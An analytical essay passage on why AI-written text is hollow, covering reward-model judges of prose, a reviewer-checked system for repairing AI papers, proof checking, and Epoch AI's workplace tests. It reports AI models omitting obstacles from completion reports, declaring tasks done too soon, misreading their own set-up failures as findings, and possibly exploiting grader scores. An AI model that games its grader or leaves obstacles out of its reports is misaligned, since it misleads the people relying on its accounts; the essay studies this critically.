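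Chakrabarty and colleagues compared their specialised reward model with general chatbots on 4,729 judgments of writing quality from five existing collections. Most of the chatbots barely did better than guessing, but the reward model picked the better text 74 per cent of the time. The team then had a chatbot write several revisions of a draft and used the reward model to choose among them. Nine experienced writers preferred its choices 66 per cent of the time, and 72.2 per cent when the model's scores differed by more than one point.

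Nobody retrained the chatbot for this test, so it could already produce better prose than its first draft, but it needed a judge that could recognise the better version. This counts against the idea that language models are unable to write well. The test doesn't show whether text prediction, example conversations or human ratings made the first draft worse, because choosing a better revision could compensate for any of them.

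The writers still rejected the reward model's choice about a third of the time. A chatbot trained hard to maximise these scores might also learn to exploit them, which is less of a danger when the program only picks from a few revisions. Editing for style also doesn't involve checking facts, so the librarian's invented survey could score highly if it were well written.

### Repairing research papers against their records

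In *Science or Slop?*, Oh, Lee and colleagues looked for empty connections between the parts of a scientific paper. They matched 390 AI-generated papers with human papers on similar problems and scored both sets for six faults. Each score is the share of sentences, claims or other items that have the fault.

| Fault | What counts against a paper | Pairs in which the AI paper scored worse (%) |
|---|---|---|
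| Missing cross-references | No other section refers to a section, table or figure | 90.5 |
| Cluttered diagrams | A diagram of the method contains material that doesn't explain the method | 80.9 |
| Isolated citations | The text cites a work without relating it to other work | 79.3 |
| No examples | The paper reports results without one concrete input, output or case | 76.4 |
| Repetition | At least half of a sentence copies an earlier section | 72.3 |
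| Flat argument | Nothing leads up to a main claim in the introduction | 58.6 |

With ties counted as half, the combined score identified the AI paper in 85.9 per cent of pairs, compared with 68.7 per cent for the best ordinary AI-text detector tested. Cross-references alone did better than the combined score. The human papers had all been accepted by leading venues, so part of the difference may be due to selection rather than to whether a human or an AI wrote the paper.

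The remedy keeps the same language model but gives it more information. When Oh and colleagues asked a Claude model simply to improve the papers, most of the repetition and missing connections remained. When they gave it definitions of the faults and a list of where they occurred, the scores overshot the human averages. In one paper, the model deleted four citations along with a repeated sentence. In another, it added references to three sections, three tables and two figures to the conclusion, most of which only told readers where to look.

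The full system adds a reviewer, a second model that compares each change with the original paper, the experiment's output and the code, and reverses any change they don't support. In the overloaded conclusion, the system added just one reference, to a table showing that every threshold of 32 or more beat the standard method, which supported the paper's claim that the exact threshold didn't matter much. Over three rounds of revision, the system left a gap between AI and human papers 63 per cent smaller than the best general revision method did.

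Oh and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the reviewer, the slop scores came closest to those of human papers, with a distance of 0.11, but 23 per cent of revision rounds broke a safeguard on numbers, citations or references. The complete system had a larger distance, 0.17, but broke none. Someone who looked only at the slop score would therefore have chosen the version that damaged the papers. With the reviewer alone, the distance was 0.30 and 17 per cent of rounds still broke a safeguard.

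This check goes further than Fisher's condition, which is that evidence for or against a statement should affect whether the reader sees the statement. It also suggests that some emptiness comes from the task, because the same model, with no change to its training, wrote better-connected papers once it had a list of specific faults and records to consult. When the records contained no concrete example, the model had to say so in the revised paper. Similarly, a chatbot could give the librarian a figure if it had her loan records, and otherwise say that it had no figure.

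The evidence for the remedy is limited because the scores it improved measure the same six faults that its instructions describe. Better scores partly show that the model followed those instructions. Oh and colleagues report that reviewers tended to give lower ratings to human papers with more of these faults, but this doesn't establish that readers would find the repaired AI papers less empty.

### From proofs to prose

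Mathematics has a much stricter form of checking. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions the November 2026 announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The announced proof, produced with Claude, is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A program checks that every step of a Lean proof follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. A fluent explanation can't get a faulty step accepted, though someone still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

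A developer can use the proof checker's verdict as a training reward, so that the score doesn't depend on human approval. The checker can also filter out every failed attempt. If a model's proof of a major theorem passes the checker, that shows the model can find a correct argument, but not that it makes fewer unsupported claims in conversation, because the filter would have removed its errors even if it made them as often as before.

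Rewarding a model for correct results may help outside mathematics too, because the model may learn to test its own work, notice contradictions and try another approach, which would also help it write a report. But the checker doesn't reward it for telling a reader which result is important or for leaving out an unnecessary paragraph. The librarian could still get three unnecessary sentences about engaged communities around a figure that a program has checked against her loan records.

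Software can partly check some ordinary statements. A program can compare "The library lost 14 of its 220 tools" with a database, and a search can find out whether a cited survey exists. But "Tool loss is an important consideration" would pass almost any test of truth, even though it is padding. Training on checkable tasks can therefore reduce false claims without affecting padding, unless the reward also depends on whether the answer helps.

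Recent tests by Epoch AI, a research organisation, fit this distinction. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by the standards they expect of employees. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. Claude Fable 5.1 had become reliable enough at basic charts that Epoch partly automated them. But when asked to design a graphic in the house style, the model crammed in too much information, even though it had many examples to follow.

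One would expect that pattern if training on checkable tasks mostly improves checkable work. It isn't a direct test, because open-ended tasks may be harder for other reasons, and the companies also changed much else about these models. A better test would be to train two copies of a model, one with additional checkable problems and one without, and have readers compare their ordinary prose.

### Omitted obstacles and missed findings

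The newest models show a more troubling gap between what a model finds and what it reports. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

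The model found during the task that the file was missing, but its report leaves this out. The omission doesn't come from a gap in the training text, as an invented birthday does. If the rest of the report is accurate but implies that the work is complete, it affects the reader much as paltering does.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the models, discusses the behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception". The word "deception" may overstate what an omission proves. A model could leave out the obstacle to make the reader think the task had gone well, which would be closer to lying. It could also do so because training taught it to write completion reports with little regard for what happened, which would be closer to bullshit. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know whether the obstacle affected how the model wrote the rest of the report.

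The behaviour fits the explanation that graders can't see all the facts. A grader who sees only the report may reward a polished one for seeming complete and mark down an honest one that admits the file was missing. But the increase between GPT-6 Astra and its successors doesn't show that this is the cause, because the models differ in more than their graders.

OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. The models could therefore report obstacles when the task clearly required it, so at least some omissions came from a default that the prompt could change. This doesn't show how the default arose or whether the instructions would work as well outside Codex.

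Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) offers something close to the reward explanation. He thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Mowshowitz is a commentator who bases this diagnosis on using the model and reading other people's reactions, and he doesn't compare graders. The same post quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying the company has more work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

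Greater efficiency didn't end complaints about prose either. OpenAI advertises GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol as getting better results with fewer output tokens. But *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers complained of confusing responses and of the models declaring tasks finished too soon. OpenAI thinks some reviewers missed last-minute improvements. If the complaints hold for the final version, they illustrate why a lower word count is a poor measure of substance, although output tokens also include work that users may never read.

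The latest reports on factual errors differ. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* lists improved factuality among the GPT-6 generation's advances. Two months later, the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reported in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) that developers were finding more hallucinations in GPT-6.2. Both reports need caution, because the first is a company's claim about its own product and the second relies on early users' impressions rather than a controlled measurement.

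Epoch's work shows how a competent model can still miss what matters. In the October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when its own set-up had caused them. The numbers were real and the conclusion was definite, so shortening the report or checking the 22 per cent figure would not have corrected the error.

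In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for an employee. Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, though the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to identify the key findings.

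The 17-point gap suggests that benchmark ability doesn't determine the quality of open-ended work. It doesn't show which part of training made the difference, because two companies built the models with different data and methods. Reliance on first attempts is easier to test, because a developer can have the same model write several drafts and choose among them, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did.

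Choosing among drafts would need a better judge than the model itself, because Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. If the librarian asked a model for ten drafts and let it pick the best, the drafts could cost ten times as much as one, and the model could still pick the paragraph about engaged communities.
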